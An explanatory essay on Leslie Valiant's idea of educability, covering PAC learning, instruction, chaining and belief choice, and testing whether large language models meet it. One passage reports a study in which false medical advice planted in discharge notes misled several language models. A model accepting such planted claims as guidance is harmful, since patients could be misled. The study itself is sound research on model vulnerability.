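# Leslie Valiant on whether machines and large language models can be educable

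## What Valiant means by educability

Leslie Valiant is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies which tasks computers can do with a reasonable amount of computation. In 1984 he introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical definition of machine learning, and in 2010 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In his 2024 book, *The Importance of Being Educable*, he proposes that educability sets humans apart from other species. He defines it as the capability to acquire and apply knowledge by learning from experience, being taught, and chaining together knowledge gained in both ways.

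Valiant intends the definition to apply to machines as much as to people. In *The Parameters of Educability* (2024), a short paper that followed the book, he calls it "an aspirational description of what can be usefully realized by machines". He wants it to take over a role that the word "intelligence" now fills.

### The trouble with "intelligence"

Valiant complains that nobody can state what behaviour the word "intelligence" refers to. In an interview with Guy Kawasaki, Remarkable People's *Leslie Valiant*, he recalled a report in which 24 experts on intelligence all gave somewhat different definitions. He also brought up the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose "A" once stood for "aptitude", later for "assessment", and now officially stands for nothing. In his account, the only claim made for the test is that its scores correlate with something. Intelligence testing also began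 with a correlation. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Leslie Valiant*, he explained that researchers in the early twentieth century noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and they called whatever lay behind this "intelligence". Such a correlation may be real, and useful to a college admissions office, but it doesn't give an engineer a goal to build towards. Valiant expects "artificial general intelligence" to be no more useful, since it also lacks an agreed definition.

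Learning from examples is defined by behaviour. After seeing some examples, the learner classifies new ones better than before, and anyone can check whether a program does this. From the mid-1980s researchers compared algorithms on shared datasets and kept the ones that did best. Valiant credits AI's progress to this definite goal. He also notes that neural networks did poorly on small datasets and became competitive only as the datasets grew. The definition let researchers recognize improvements, but much of the improvement came from data and computing power.

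As late as 2019, in the Oxford lecture *Can one Define Intelligence as a Computational Phenomenon?*, Valiant still hoped to define broader aspects of intelligence by adding reasoning to learning. He kept that plan when he defined educability, but he added instruction and no longer called the result intelligence.

### PAC learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) starts from the observation that people can recognize a table without being able to say what procedure they use. Valiant defined learning as acquiring such a procedure without explicit programming, and asked what a machine could learn this way in a feasible number of steps.

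The definition has since settled into a standard form, which the lecture slides of UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory* set out. Take a class C of possible rules, each of which sorts cases into "yes" and "no". One of them, c, is the true rule, and the learner does not know which. Cases arrive at random from some probability distribution D, each with its correct label. The learner studies a number of them and puts forward a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it disagrees with c on a fresh case from D. The class C is PAC learnable if one algorithm can do the following for every rule c in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and ½:

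- with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε;
- it does so in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length n of the description of a case, and the size of the rule c.

"Approximately correct" refers to the accuracy, ε, and "probably" to the confidence, 1 − δ. Polynomial time means that the work grows like a fixed power of these quantities, such as n², whereas the work of an infeasible method might double with every added feature. Valiant's 1984 version used a single parameter, h, for both accuracy and confidence, requiring an error of at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h.

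How many examples does this take? Suppose the learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, the true one among them, and picks any candidate that fits every example it has seen. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois' *PAC Learning* (2025) show that the following number m of examples is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In the proof, a rule is bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

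With 2^20 candidate rules, about a million, ln|H| is 13.86, and for 99% confidence ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Dividing their sum, 18.47, by a permitted error of 5% gives 370, so a few hundred labelled examples are enough to choose among a million rules. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 examples, whereas halving the permitted error doubles the requirement to 739.

A learner with enough examples still has to find a rule that fits them. Consider rules of the form "yes if any of these conditions holds", built from 100 yes-or-no features. A rule can use each feature's presence, its absence, or neither, so there are 3^100 rules, roughly 5 × 10^47. By the same formula, 2,290 examples suffice, but no computer could try every rule. In the shortcut given in the Illinois notes, the learner starts with a rule that contains every possible condition and, for each "no" example, removes the conditions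 that the example meets. If any rule of this form fits the data, the remaining rule does. Other classes of rule have no known shortcut, and modern cryptography depends on that, because an eavesdropper who has collected many encrypted messages must not be able to learn how to read the next one.

The guarantee is an average over the distribution D. A rule with 5% error may be wrong on every case of some rare kind, as long as that kind makes up less than 5% of the total. The guarantee no longer holds if cases start coming from a different distribution. Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll in the Mindscape podcast episode *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People* that "over any single case the promise is very weak". He concludes that anyone who puts AI into a safety-critical application should be very careful.

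### The three requirements and their setting

PAC learning is the formal model of *learning from experience*, one requirement of educability. It covers supervised learning, where a person labels the examples, and self-supervised learning, where the labels come from the data itself, as when a program learns to predict the next word of a text.

*Being taught by instruction* is the ability to take in an explicit formula, recipe, program or series of steps and later apply it to particular situations. Valiant models this ability on universal Turing computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could read a description of any other computing machine and then carry out that machine's steps on a given input. Similarly, a learner that is teachable in this sense can take on any procedure that someone can write down, within the limits of its memory and time. The learner should also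 need to be told only once. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) speaks of "one-time instruction" that the learner understands without thousands of similar instructions to clear up the meaning. In 1984 he had placed learning and being programmed at opposite extremes and described many familiar ways of learning as hybrids of the two, whereas educability requires a single system to be capable of both.

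*Chaining* is the ability to combine pieces of knowledge acquired at different times, by either route, and apply the combination to the situation at hand. For example, someone planning an evening out might imagine leaving at six, use one piece of knowledge to predict the traffic, and use another to decide what to do about it. Valiant models chaining with Robust Logic, a system for reasoning with rules that hold only approximately because the reasoner learned them from data. He presented the system in *Robust logics* in 2000.

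An educable system needs a *Mind's Eye*, a working memory that represents a situation as a set of objects with properties ("green", "dog") and relations between them ("inside"). Applying a rule to the scene updates it, for example by adding a predicted property to an object. The system must also be able to use symbolic names freely, so that a teacher can introduce a new concept under an arbitrary name. The learner can then collect examples under that name, or memorize a stated rule for recognizing the concept, and use the concept in further learning like any other.

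A visit to the doctor can involve all three requirements. In *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a *New Yorker* article about the book, Rothman imagines a physician whose patient has a pain in the side. She knows about appendicitis from medical school and rules it out. She notices a logo on the patient's water bottle that she has seen on her brother's bicycle, remembers an article about dangerous bike lanes, asks whether the patient cycles, and concludes that the patient bruised a rib in a fall. Medical school and the article are instruction. She recognizes the logo from experience, and Valiant expects someone who has seen a thousand cases to recognize a real appendicitis the same way. To reach the diagnosis, she has to chain together facts that nobody had told her were related.

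Some education fits the scheme less neatly. In a review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, Cummins grants that reading Plato's *Republic* with a good instructor is acquiring a theory by instruction, but asks what applying it would mean, short of designing an ideal society. Cummins seems to interpret "applying" too narrowly. Valiant counts political theories among the things one person can pass to another, and a student who later judges an election speech by Plato's standards has applied the book to a particular situation. But Cummins is right that success is much harder to check in such cases than in rocket science.

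### Memorizing, imitation and IQ

A learner that only memorized its 370 labelled cases could not label a new one. The formula for m shows why. Suppose cases have ten yes-or-no features, so that only 1,024 different cases exist, and let H contain every possible way of labelling them. The learner can then fit any labels, but H has 2^1024 members, and at the same accuracy and confidence the formula gives about 14,300 examples, many more than there are cases. A learner can generalize only because it restricts the rules it will consider. Instruction does involve storing something word for word, but the learner must also be able to use it in situations the teacher never mentioned.

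Imitation comes closer to educability. Kawasaki raised an example from the book, in which chimpanzees in a zoo escaped over a wall using a fallen tree, and others watched and did the same. Valiant said they were not educable. The first animal over had solved a problem and looked "pretty smart", and the rest had copied it well. He allowed that copying is in some sense like learning from another's explicit description, but said human instruction is far more general. A student can sit through thirty lectures on quantum mechanics and come out able to do a good deal without repeating any of the experiments.

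Valiant sees IQ tests as measuring what people bring to the test, whereas a test of educability would measure what they acquire during it, over an hour or a whole semester, from material chosen so that earlier knowledge gives no help. No such test exists yet, and he says he does not know how educability varies between people or whether training can raise it. He also doubts that one number could ever rank educated minds, because learners differ in what they have been taught, how they manage their working memory and whom they choose to believe, and a policy that works well in one environment may fail in another.

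### What animals share with people

Valiant claims that humans are unique in integrating all three requirements, not in having any one of them. Whatever feature one picks, he told Mindscape, some animal turns out to have it. Animals a hundred million years ago could presumably learn from experience to move towards the light if food lay there. Chaining, he told the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?*, is a low-level kind of reasoning that "even the simplest animals have". Even instruction has precedents, since an ape that watches a long demonstration of how to get food out of a tube can sometimes repeat it. Valiant compares the three requirements to Newton's laws of mechanics, which together define a much richer system than any one of them alone, and he holds that no two of the requirements would be enough.

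Critics can argue that the combination of abilities Valiant calls educability may not be exclusively human if several species have some of each. A listener to the Mindscape interview pointed to the waggle dance, which young honeybees partly learn from older ones, as a case of learning both from experience and from others, and wondered whether bees might chain as well. The HeraldNet column *Chimps can do something that AI can’t* describes experimental evidence that chimpanzees weigh stronger evidence against weaker and revise their beliefs.

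Valiant's formal definition handles the bees fairly well. A dance tells other bees where food is, so a bee that follows one is filling in a direction and a distance in a routine it already has. Being taught in the universal sense means learning the routine itself. The apes are a harder case, because a demonstrated sequence of steps is a short routine. Here Valiant claims only a difference of degree, saying that humans are "certainly much better at this". That is surely true, but whether the combination is unique to humans then depends on how much instruction counts as enough, and he has not set a threshold.

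The historical record cannot easily settle the matter either, because educability may have evolved long before civilization appeared. Valiant guesses that the capability may be 300,000 years old and may have first evolved in a species before ours. On his account, it had little effect until people had built up enough knowledge to be worth sharing. Carroll raised a more basic objection, that a clear definition alone does not show that educability made civilization possible. Valiant replied that human culture spreads by the transfer of explicit theories, so at least that part is essential, and he called the whole model "a candidate". He has run no experiments on people or animals to test it.

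### Scalable and robust models

Valiant argues that people can learn something about nature from a mathematical definition, without experiments. His argument relies on two properties that he thinks a good computational model must have.

A model is *scalable* if it specifies mathematically what goes in and what comes out, and if some known polynomial-time computation achieves this. The second condition rules out accounts of the mind that would need an astronomical amount of computing. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Valiant suggests that the prediction failed partly because it came before people appreciated that cognition handles enormous amounts of information and needs mechanisms that remain computationally feasible at that scale.

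A model is *robust* if changing its details doesn't change its power. The standard example is Turing's machine. Other mathematicians defined mechanical calculation in quite different ways, and none of their definitions turned out to be more powerful. This is good evidence that Turing had found something real and not just a convenient formalism. PAC learning is robust in a similar way, since David Haussler and colleagues proved in 1991 that many variants of its definition are equivalent. Valiant also counts it as a kind of robustness that many different algorithms can meet the same specification. For example, decision trees and neural networks both learn from examples, and the same definition of success applies to both.

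The case for educability's robustness is less complete. Its three component models are each well established, and Valiant argues that anyone else who tried to formalize the same idea would probably arrive at something similar. This argument is weaker support than the equivalence proofs for Turing machines and PAC learning. The definition also leaves many choices open, including the size of the Mind's Eye, the learning algorithm, the concepts a learner starts with and the material it studies. Valiant calls these parameters and compares them to a computer's memory and clock speed, which vary between machines without changing what a computer is. Evolution and upbringing fix most of these parameters for a person, but anyone who builds an educable machine has to choose them all.

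## Whether a machine could be educable in principle

Valiant told the Harvard Gazette that machines can be made educable, and that people will eventually be unable to claim any fundamental difference from them. His reasons, scattered over several papers and interviews, amount to this argument:

1. Educability is a specification of behaviour. It states what information goes into a system and what must come out.
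2. For each of the three requirements, researchers know a computation that meets the specification in polynomial time.
3. A single system can combine these computations.
4. So a machine can be educable.

The specification covers only behaviour, so even someone who doubts that machines can understand anything or have experiences could accept all four steps.

Valiant also appeals to Alan Turing's thesis, which he summarized on Mindscape as the claim that machines can do everything humans do. He said there are good scientific reasons to believe it. The usual textbook version is narrower and says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Extending it to everything humans do requires the further assumption that the workings of the brain are computable. The four-step argument does not depend on either version, because it relies on algorithms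 that already exist. Turing's thesis matters only for the further claim that a machine could be *as* educable as a person.

The thesis doesn't specify what an engineer should simulate. Valiant said on Remarkable People that Turing's imitation test, in which a machine must pass for a person, has a similar shortcoming because it doesn't specify how to build the machine.

### Rules that nobody can learn from examples

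Efficient learning algorithms exist for some classes of rules and probably not for others. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant studied three fairly simple classes: formulas built from "and", "or" and "not"; machines that read symbols one at a time and have a fixed number of internal states; and simplified neural networks. They proved that a polynomial-time learner for any of these classes could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system, even if the learner did only slightly better than guessing.

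Their proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her and keeps secret the "trapdoor" that lets her decrypt them. Eve wants to read what Bob sends to Alice. She can encrypt messages of her own with Alice's program, which gives her as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as she likes. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption rule. If Eve could learn that rule efficiently from examples, she could read Bob's messages, and cryptographers believe that she can't. Angluin showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that formulas and several other classes remain unlearnable even when the learner can choose which cases to ask about, given similar assumptions about cryptography.

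Alice's decryption rule is nevertheless short and quick to apply. If she told Eve the trapdoor, Eve could immediately decrypt everything. A rule can therefore be easy to teach even if no feasible amount of experience would reveal it, which is a good reason to count instruction as a separate requirement.

These results don't refute Valiant's argument, since people can't learn such rules from examples either. But they mean that the claim that learning from experience has a polynomial-time realization can say only that a machine can efficiently learn some useful classes of rules. The evidence on whether those classes include what people learn comes from practice. Children learn the meanings of words easily, and language models learn to write fluent paragraphs, but Valiant acknowledges that no one has worked out what makes natural language learnable.

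### Whether the parts work together

A system that combines three feasible computations may still be infeasible. For example, a universal machine can carry out any program a teacher gives it, in time polynomial in the number of steps the program takes. But some programs take billions of years, others never stop, and no general method can determine whether a given program will stop. An educable machine therefore needs a limit on how long it follows a teacher's instructions.

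Repeated chaining can also make the computation unmanageably large. Suppose a rule doubles the number of objects in the Mind's Eye. Applying it once is fast, because the time required is proportional to the size of the scene. But after forty applications, a single object has become about a trillion.

Even a method that runs in polynomial time may be too slow to use. The original encoding for Robust Logic, Valiant's system for chaining learned rules, can need a yes-or-no variable for every possible relation between every pair of objects in a scene. Each relation then needs 100 variables for ten objects and ten billion for a text of 100,000 words. Valiant concedes that the encoding isn't practicable for large windows of text.

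Learning a combined rule directly can be harder for a machine than learning separate rules and chaining them. In one of Valiant's examples, a rule that tests four conditions and a rule that tests three merge into one that tests five. With 1,000 possible conditions, there are about 41 billion groups of four and 8 trillion groups of five. In the worst case, the running time of the best known learning algorithms grows exponentially with the size of the group.

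The best reply on Valiant's behalf is that the Mind's Eye can be small. If working memory holds only ten objects, the number of pairs stays manageable and no rule can fill it with a trillion things. There is also some experimental evidence. In 2008 Loizos Michael and Valiant ran a laptop-scale system that learned rules from text and chained them, and the chaining improved its predictions of missing words. The system combined two of the requirements on a small scale, without instruction. The example of people shows that a machine could combine all three only if Valiant's definition describes people correctly and a machine can do what a brain does. An argument from that example therefore relies on Turing's thesis, which the four-step argument was supposed to do without.

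### How much is enough

An ordinary computer already follows the programs that people give it. With one added program that learns decision trees from data and another that applies if-then rules in sequence, a laptop from 1990 can do a little of everything Valiant requires. It could also meet his demand for integration in a small domain if the rules referred to concepts that the decision trees had learned. If any degree of these abilities counts, machines became educable decades ago and the conclusion is true but uninteresting, but the known algorithms don't establish the conclusion if a human degree is required. The definition needs a threshold or a measure of degree.

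Valiant's book, in a phrase Rothman quotes, says that educable people apply what they have learned "for purposes not foreseen" when they learned it. Computers may differ from people in this respect. A computer with a route-finding program finds routes, while a student who learns the same method may notice that it can also find the shortest chain of acquaintances between two strangers. A test could check for this kind of transfer, although someone would still have to choose the pass mark.

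Valiant proposes a test for people that would score only what they learn while taking it, but nobody has developed it yet. Carroll pointed out on Mindscape that an examiner can't be sure the person hasn't thought about something similar before. Valiant agreed that this is difficult and suggested using artificial questions or a subject so obscure that nobody would be expected to know it.

Testing a language model on an obscure text does little to rule out prior knowledge, because the model may have trained on that text. An invented language or game would be safer. Unlike a person, a machine can be copied, so an examiner could give one copy a lesson and an exam, and give another copy only the exam. The difference in their scores would show what the lesson had added.

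### The choices a builder has to make

A good score on such a test would still depend on how the designers had set up the machine. In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant discusses the parameters they must choose. A standard learning system has two obvious ones, its algorithm and its training data. An educable system has many more, including these:

- *Belief choice* is the policy for deciding which outside information to accept.
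- *Belief verification* is how the system checks what others tell it, and how much effort it spends on checking.
- *Reasoning methods* are procedures that a teacher can add to the basic ability to chain. Arithmetic, formal logic and statistics are examples, and someone has to decide which of them the machine should learn.
- *Management of the Mind's Eye* covers which objects and facts to bring into working memory, how long to keep them there, and which rule to apply when several fit.
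- *Concept formation* is the policy for introducing new concepts. A system that forms too few will miss useful regularities, and one that forms too many will spread its examples thinly among them.

Valiant denies that any single scale can rank minds or machines. Two imaginary learners that differ only in how they choose beliefs show why. One accepts every claim it hears and the other accepts none. If a learner gains one point for each true belief and loses four for each false one, the trusting learner gains an average of 0.75 points per claim in a school where 95% of claims are true. On a website where only half are true, it loses an average of 1.5. The sceptic scores zero in both places, so it does worse than the trusting learner in the school but better on the website.

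An examiner could average the two results, but would first have to decide how much each environment should count, and the definition of educability doesn't specify this. If one machine did better than another in every environment, it would still be reasonable to call it more educable. But Valiant's argument rules out a scale that ranks *all* learners.

Some recent work on measuring AI also uses several dimensions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes an "ability profile" that researchers use to predict how an AI model will do on unfamiliar tasks. The profile describes what a model can already do, whereas a profile of educability would have to describe what it can acquire.

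### Whom the machine should believe

Belief choice is the most troublesome parameter, because nothing in Valiant's model checks whether a taught belief is true. He said on Mindscape that he hadn't fully appreciated this weakness until he worked on the model. An educable system can take in a theory and start applying it a minute later, whether or not the theory is true.

Part of the difficulty comes from instruction itself. A student who insisted on verifying everything would lose the main advantage of being taught, so public education depends on trusting the teacher. Evolution adds to the problem for people. In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, Valiant observes that our ancestors faced no deliberate deception when they learned to find food or shelter, so trusting their senses served them well. Today many people manufacture information to influence others, and someone who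 hears about an event on the other side of the world usually can't check it in person.

People have policies for choosing what to believe. Psychologists have found that when two people tell children different things, the children tend to believe some kinds of people over others, such as a parent or someone who seems to know the subject. Adults favour theories that fit what they and their friends already think. A machine could use either kind of policy, but both can go wrong. A policy based on sources fails when a trusted source is mistaken or someone impersonates it. Under a policy based on fit, the order of lessons matters, because a machine that learns a falsehood first may later reject a truth that conflicts with it.

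The machine could check some taught rules against its own experience. Suppose a teacher gives it a rule that is wrong in more than 5% of cases. The chance that the rule gets 90 random cases right is below 0.95^90, or about 1%. So a rule that passes 90 such checks very probably has an error of 5% or less. Finding a rule from scratch takes many more examples: choosing among a million candidates at the same accuracy and confidence took 370. But the machine needs correctly labelled cases from the situations where it will use the rule. It can't get them for a distant event or a historical claim, and 90 random cases may include none of the rare ones in which a rule is dangerous.

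Valiant also notes that people can follow a film and draw out its implications whether it is fact or fiction. Understanding a theory is thus separate from believing it. A machine could likewise store a claim as "what this document states" and reason about its consequences without acting on it. The builder would then have to decide under what conditions the machine should come to believe the claim.

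A study of medical misinformation, which is not Valiant's own example, shows what can happen when AI models rely on untrusted text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues took real hospital discharge notes, added one false recommendation to each, and gave them to language models. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. The researchers also tested the models on health myths from Reddit. The 20 models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Larger models tended to be less susceptible, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions.

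The models behaved as if they had a crude policy of trusting text that reads like a doctor's. This policy is reasonable, since most discharge notes are presumably right, but it fails against anyone who can imitate the style. All the models date from before February 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones. The study also tested only what the models did with a claim they were given. An educable machine would keep the claim about cold milk and might combine it with other knowledge when advising later patients.

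Checking for truth wouldn't protect a machine from harmful aims. An instruction to deceive customers isn't true or false, so no set of labelled cases can show that it is an error. Valiant calls educability morally neutral, and he warned on Mindscape that machines, like people, are very easy to educate to do things one doesn't want done. The builder of a system that only learns from examples has to choose the training set. Once a machine is educable, Valiant said on Remarkable People, "the problems pile up", because someone must also choose which beliefs to give it, and nobody knows which beliefs are best to teach even to humans.

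### Whether the risk would be like that of chemistry

Valiant still thinks that people can manage educable machines. He expects machines to become better at learning, reasoning and taking in theories, which are processes that people also use and scientists partly understand. He therefore rejects the fear that machines will become superintelligent in some way nobody understands and then take over. He compares AI to chemistry, where accidents and misuse happen but people know enough to take sensible precautions. He also compares it to a new drug, which goes through thorough tests even though nobody can predict the outcome and the tests may miss something. He adds that it would be absurd to give a machine control without being sure how it would use that control.

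The weakness in this reasoning is that knowing what kind of process produced a system doesn't reveal what the system has learned. Two hypotheses can each have an error of 1% and still disagree on as many as 2% of cases. PAC learning theory guarantees the error rate of each but doesn't identify the cases that either gets wrong. Valiant has made similar points. Asian Scientist's *Biological Evolution & Machine Learning Are Similar* (2016) quotes him as saying that machine learning works in many applications although "there's no knowledge of what makes things work". In his 2026 paper, he proves that a machine could learn certain rules, but cautions that we can't assume the algorithm learns exactly those. It may find another function that does just as well on the test data.

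Another problem with the comparison to drugs is that a drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, whereas an educable machine goes on learning. If the machine holds 10,000 rules, a new one could in principle combine with any of them, and the original tests covered none of those combinations. Its owners would have to repeat the tests as it learned, or restrict who may teach it and what it may accept.

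## Whether large language models are educable

When his book came out in 2024, Valiant did not consider large language models educable. Guy Kawasaki asked him on Remarkable People whether ChatGPT is educable, and he replied that it meets only one of the three requirements, learning from examples. That December, in his paper on the parameters of educability, Valiant concluded that present-day AI systems in general are not educable either.

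By May 2026 Valiant had changed part of this view. He now observes that most language models can answer the question "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" although nobody trained them on which kitchen appliances Greek philosophers owned. The answer requires combining when Aristotle lived, when the machine was invented, and the rule that people can't own things that don't exist yet. Valiant presumes that models do this as people do, by chaining rules that they learned separately. He now objects that no principle justifies trusting the result. This is a different criticism from saying that models can't chain rules, and the evidence for each has to be weighed separately.

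### What next-token training rules out

Valiant based his 2024 verdict on the fact that developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. On Mindscape he said that models are very good at this, but that people who see other abilities in them, such as reasoning, are relying on intuition, and that such abilities are very hard to prove. He said the models might by luck be doing something more, but he thought it quite likely that they weren't. He told Kawasaki that ChatGPT stores vast numbers of sentences, so its next syllable will probably come from a phrase that people have used many times.

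His demand for proof is fair. As he said on Mindscape, we tend to be impressed by anyone who can produce five smooth sentences in a row, which may be easier than we think after training on a billion examples. But the training task doesn't limit what a model may learn in order to do it. Suppose a text contains the words "the sum of 4,817 and 2,096 is". Few documents contain that sum, so a program that predicts the next token correctly on many such lines must have learned some way of adding. PAC learning theory allows for this because it doesn't prescribe a method. Experiments are needed to find out which abilities a model has learned.

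Training has also changed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, learned partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. "Trained to predict the next syllable" therefore describes only the first stage of building such a model. Valiant could correctly reply that trial and feedback is still learning from experience. But this experience is practice at chaining, which is a good reason to expect the model to be able to chain. It is a weaker reason to trust each step, since a faulty argument that reaches the right answer earns the same reward.

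Valiant told Kawasaki that language models have no information about yesterday's news, because their training ended long before, and that they would therefore fail Turing's test on a technicality. This example is now out of date, since chatbots can search the web and report yesterday's news. But the search results are only added to the model's input for that conversation. They don't change the model, so it will have to look the news up again in the next conversation.

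### Following an instruction

As for being taught by instruction, current models easily apply a short rule that a user states in the same conversation. If a user defines an arbitrary symbol once, saying that a ★ b means "double a and add b", a chatbot can work out that 2 ★ 5 is 9 and that 3 ★ (2 ★ 5) is 15.

Longer instruction is a harder test. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book of Kalamang, a newly documented language that was absent from the models' training data, and asked them to translate between it and English. The models' success suggested that they had learned a language by reading about it. But a grammar book contains many translated example sentences as well as explanations, and a model could learn from the examples without using the explanations.

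Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, sorted the book into translated examples, which made up less than a fifth of its words, and explanatory text. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the examples, the explanatory text or the whole book, and had it translate 100 test sentences. They scored the translations by how closely their characters and words matched a reference version, with 100 as a perfect match.

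| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

With the whole book, Gemini scored only 0.7 points higher than with the glossed examples when translating into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower than with the plain examples when translating into English. The explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but a 9,000-token word list helped more, giving a score of 29.1 into Kalamang. With a small selection of example sentences, about 800 tokens, the model scored 38.9, higher than with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small conventional translation program on the book's examples, and it scored within 0.2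 points of Gemini with the whole book. The model had mostly learned from the examples rather than from instruction, and learning from examples is the one requirement that Valiant had already granted.

This doesn't show that the model was unable to use explicit grammar. The book was written to describe Kalamang to linguists, not to teach people to speak it. The researchers also gave Gemini the examples with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order, in place of the explanations. It was then up to 3% better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones than with the examples alone, and up to 8% better than with the whole book. There is also no good measure of how much a person would gain from the explanations, because the human translator in the original study could learn from examples during the test. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a 2024 model, so its scores don't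 show how the models of late 2026 would do with the same book.

### Keeping what it was told

Valiant's requirement also includes the word "thereafter". A student who learns the ★ rule on Monday can use it on Friday, but a language model that starts a new conversation has no record of it. There are two common ways around this.

One is to save the rule as a note, which the software around the model stores and inserts into later conversations. Valiant's definition concerns behaviour, so there is no reason to exclude the notes from the system under test, and a model with notes can pass the test for the ★ rule. People also keep most of what they know outside working memory and fetch it when they need it. Retrieval gets harder as the number of notes grows, because the software has to find the right one even when the new situation doesn't resemble it. The physician in the *New Yorker* example remembered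 an article about bike lanes although her patient had said nothing about cycling.

The other way is to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. This changes the model itself, but developers normally do it with many examples. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models on facts about fictional people, and the models then recalled the individual facts perfectly. To achieve this, the researchers wrote each fact as a question and answer in 30 different wordings, which is far from Valiant's "one-time instruction".

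His 2024 verdict has thus held up best on retention. He also wrote that year that AI systems generally don't stand alone, because people select the examples they learn from and any knowledge programmed into them. Web search and saved notes have made this less true. A chatbot that reads whatever a search returns and saves some of it for later already needs a policy for choosing what to believe.

### Combining two facts

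That fine-tuning experiment was mainly meant to test chaining. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", to see whether a model that had learned both facts could name the city where Russ's spouse was born. Earlier studies had asked such questions about real people, but a model may have seen the answer to the combined question in its training data, which was impossible with invented people.

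For 450 of the sets, the training data included the combined question as well as the separate facts, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts and had to combine them in the test. The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They did well on the new combinations when they could write out a chain of thought, naming Hay before the city, but all four did no better than chance when they had to give the city immediately.

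The researchers looked for the cause in a language model's layers, which process text in a fixed order. To answer at once, the model has to retrieve "Hay" in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should have left the models with about 50% accuracy. The researchers then forced the right order in Llama by training the first kind of fact into the lower layers and the second kind into higher ones, but it still performed close to chance. Rewarding the model for representing "Hay" internally didn't help either.

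In other conditions, however, models could combine two invented facts without writing anything down if both had appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are certainly capable of such silent reasoning, and warn against inferring from an artificial set-up that models generally lack this ability.

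Valiant's definition of chaining allows the steps to be written down, as people do with pencil and paper. Once a model has written "Hay", the name is part of its input and the second fact is an ordinary lookup. In his 2026 paper, Valiant likewise counts chain of thought as chaining, carried out on pieces of language. On this evidence, even the small models of 2024 could chain two separately learned facts if they wrote down the step in between.

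### A proof of Valiant's own conjecture

In November 2026, AI models produced chains much longer than two facts on a problem that Valiant had posed in 1979. The *determinant* of a square table of numbers, which is ad − bc for a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), takes a feasible number of additions and multiplications to compute, even for large tables. The *permanent* has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and Valiant conjectured that computing it for large tables takes an infeasible number of these operations. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, which asks whether some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

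*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude proved the conjecture, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Anthropic's staff helped improve the presentation. About four hours later, OpenAI published its own AI-generated proof, also with a Lean version.

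The proofs are hard to reconcile with Valiant's picture of a program that continues familiar phrases. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, outlines Claude's method. The method adapts a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. Claude proves one with an argument about the ranks of matrices and the other with diagonalization, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Each of these ideas was already in the literature, but nobody had combined them to prove this result. Researchers in the best-known programme on the problem had planned to use algebraic geometry, but Claude's proof uses essentially none. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told *New Scientist* that the advance goes far beyond the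 techniques mathematicians had before.

This is chaining in Valiant's sense, at great length and in a situation that had no worked example. It is not evidence about learning from instruction, since the models had presumably learned the mathematics in training. It also doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

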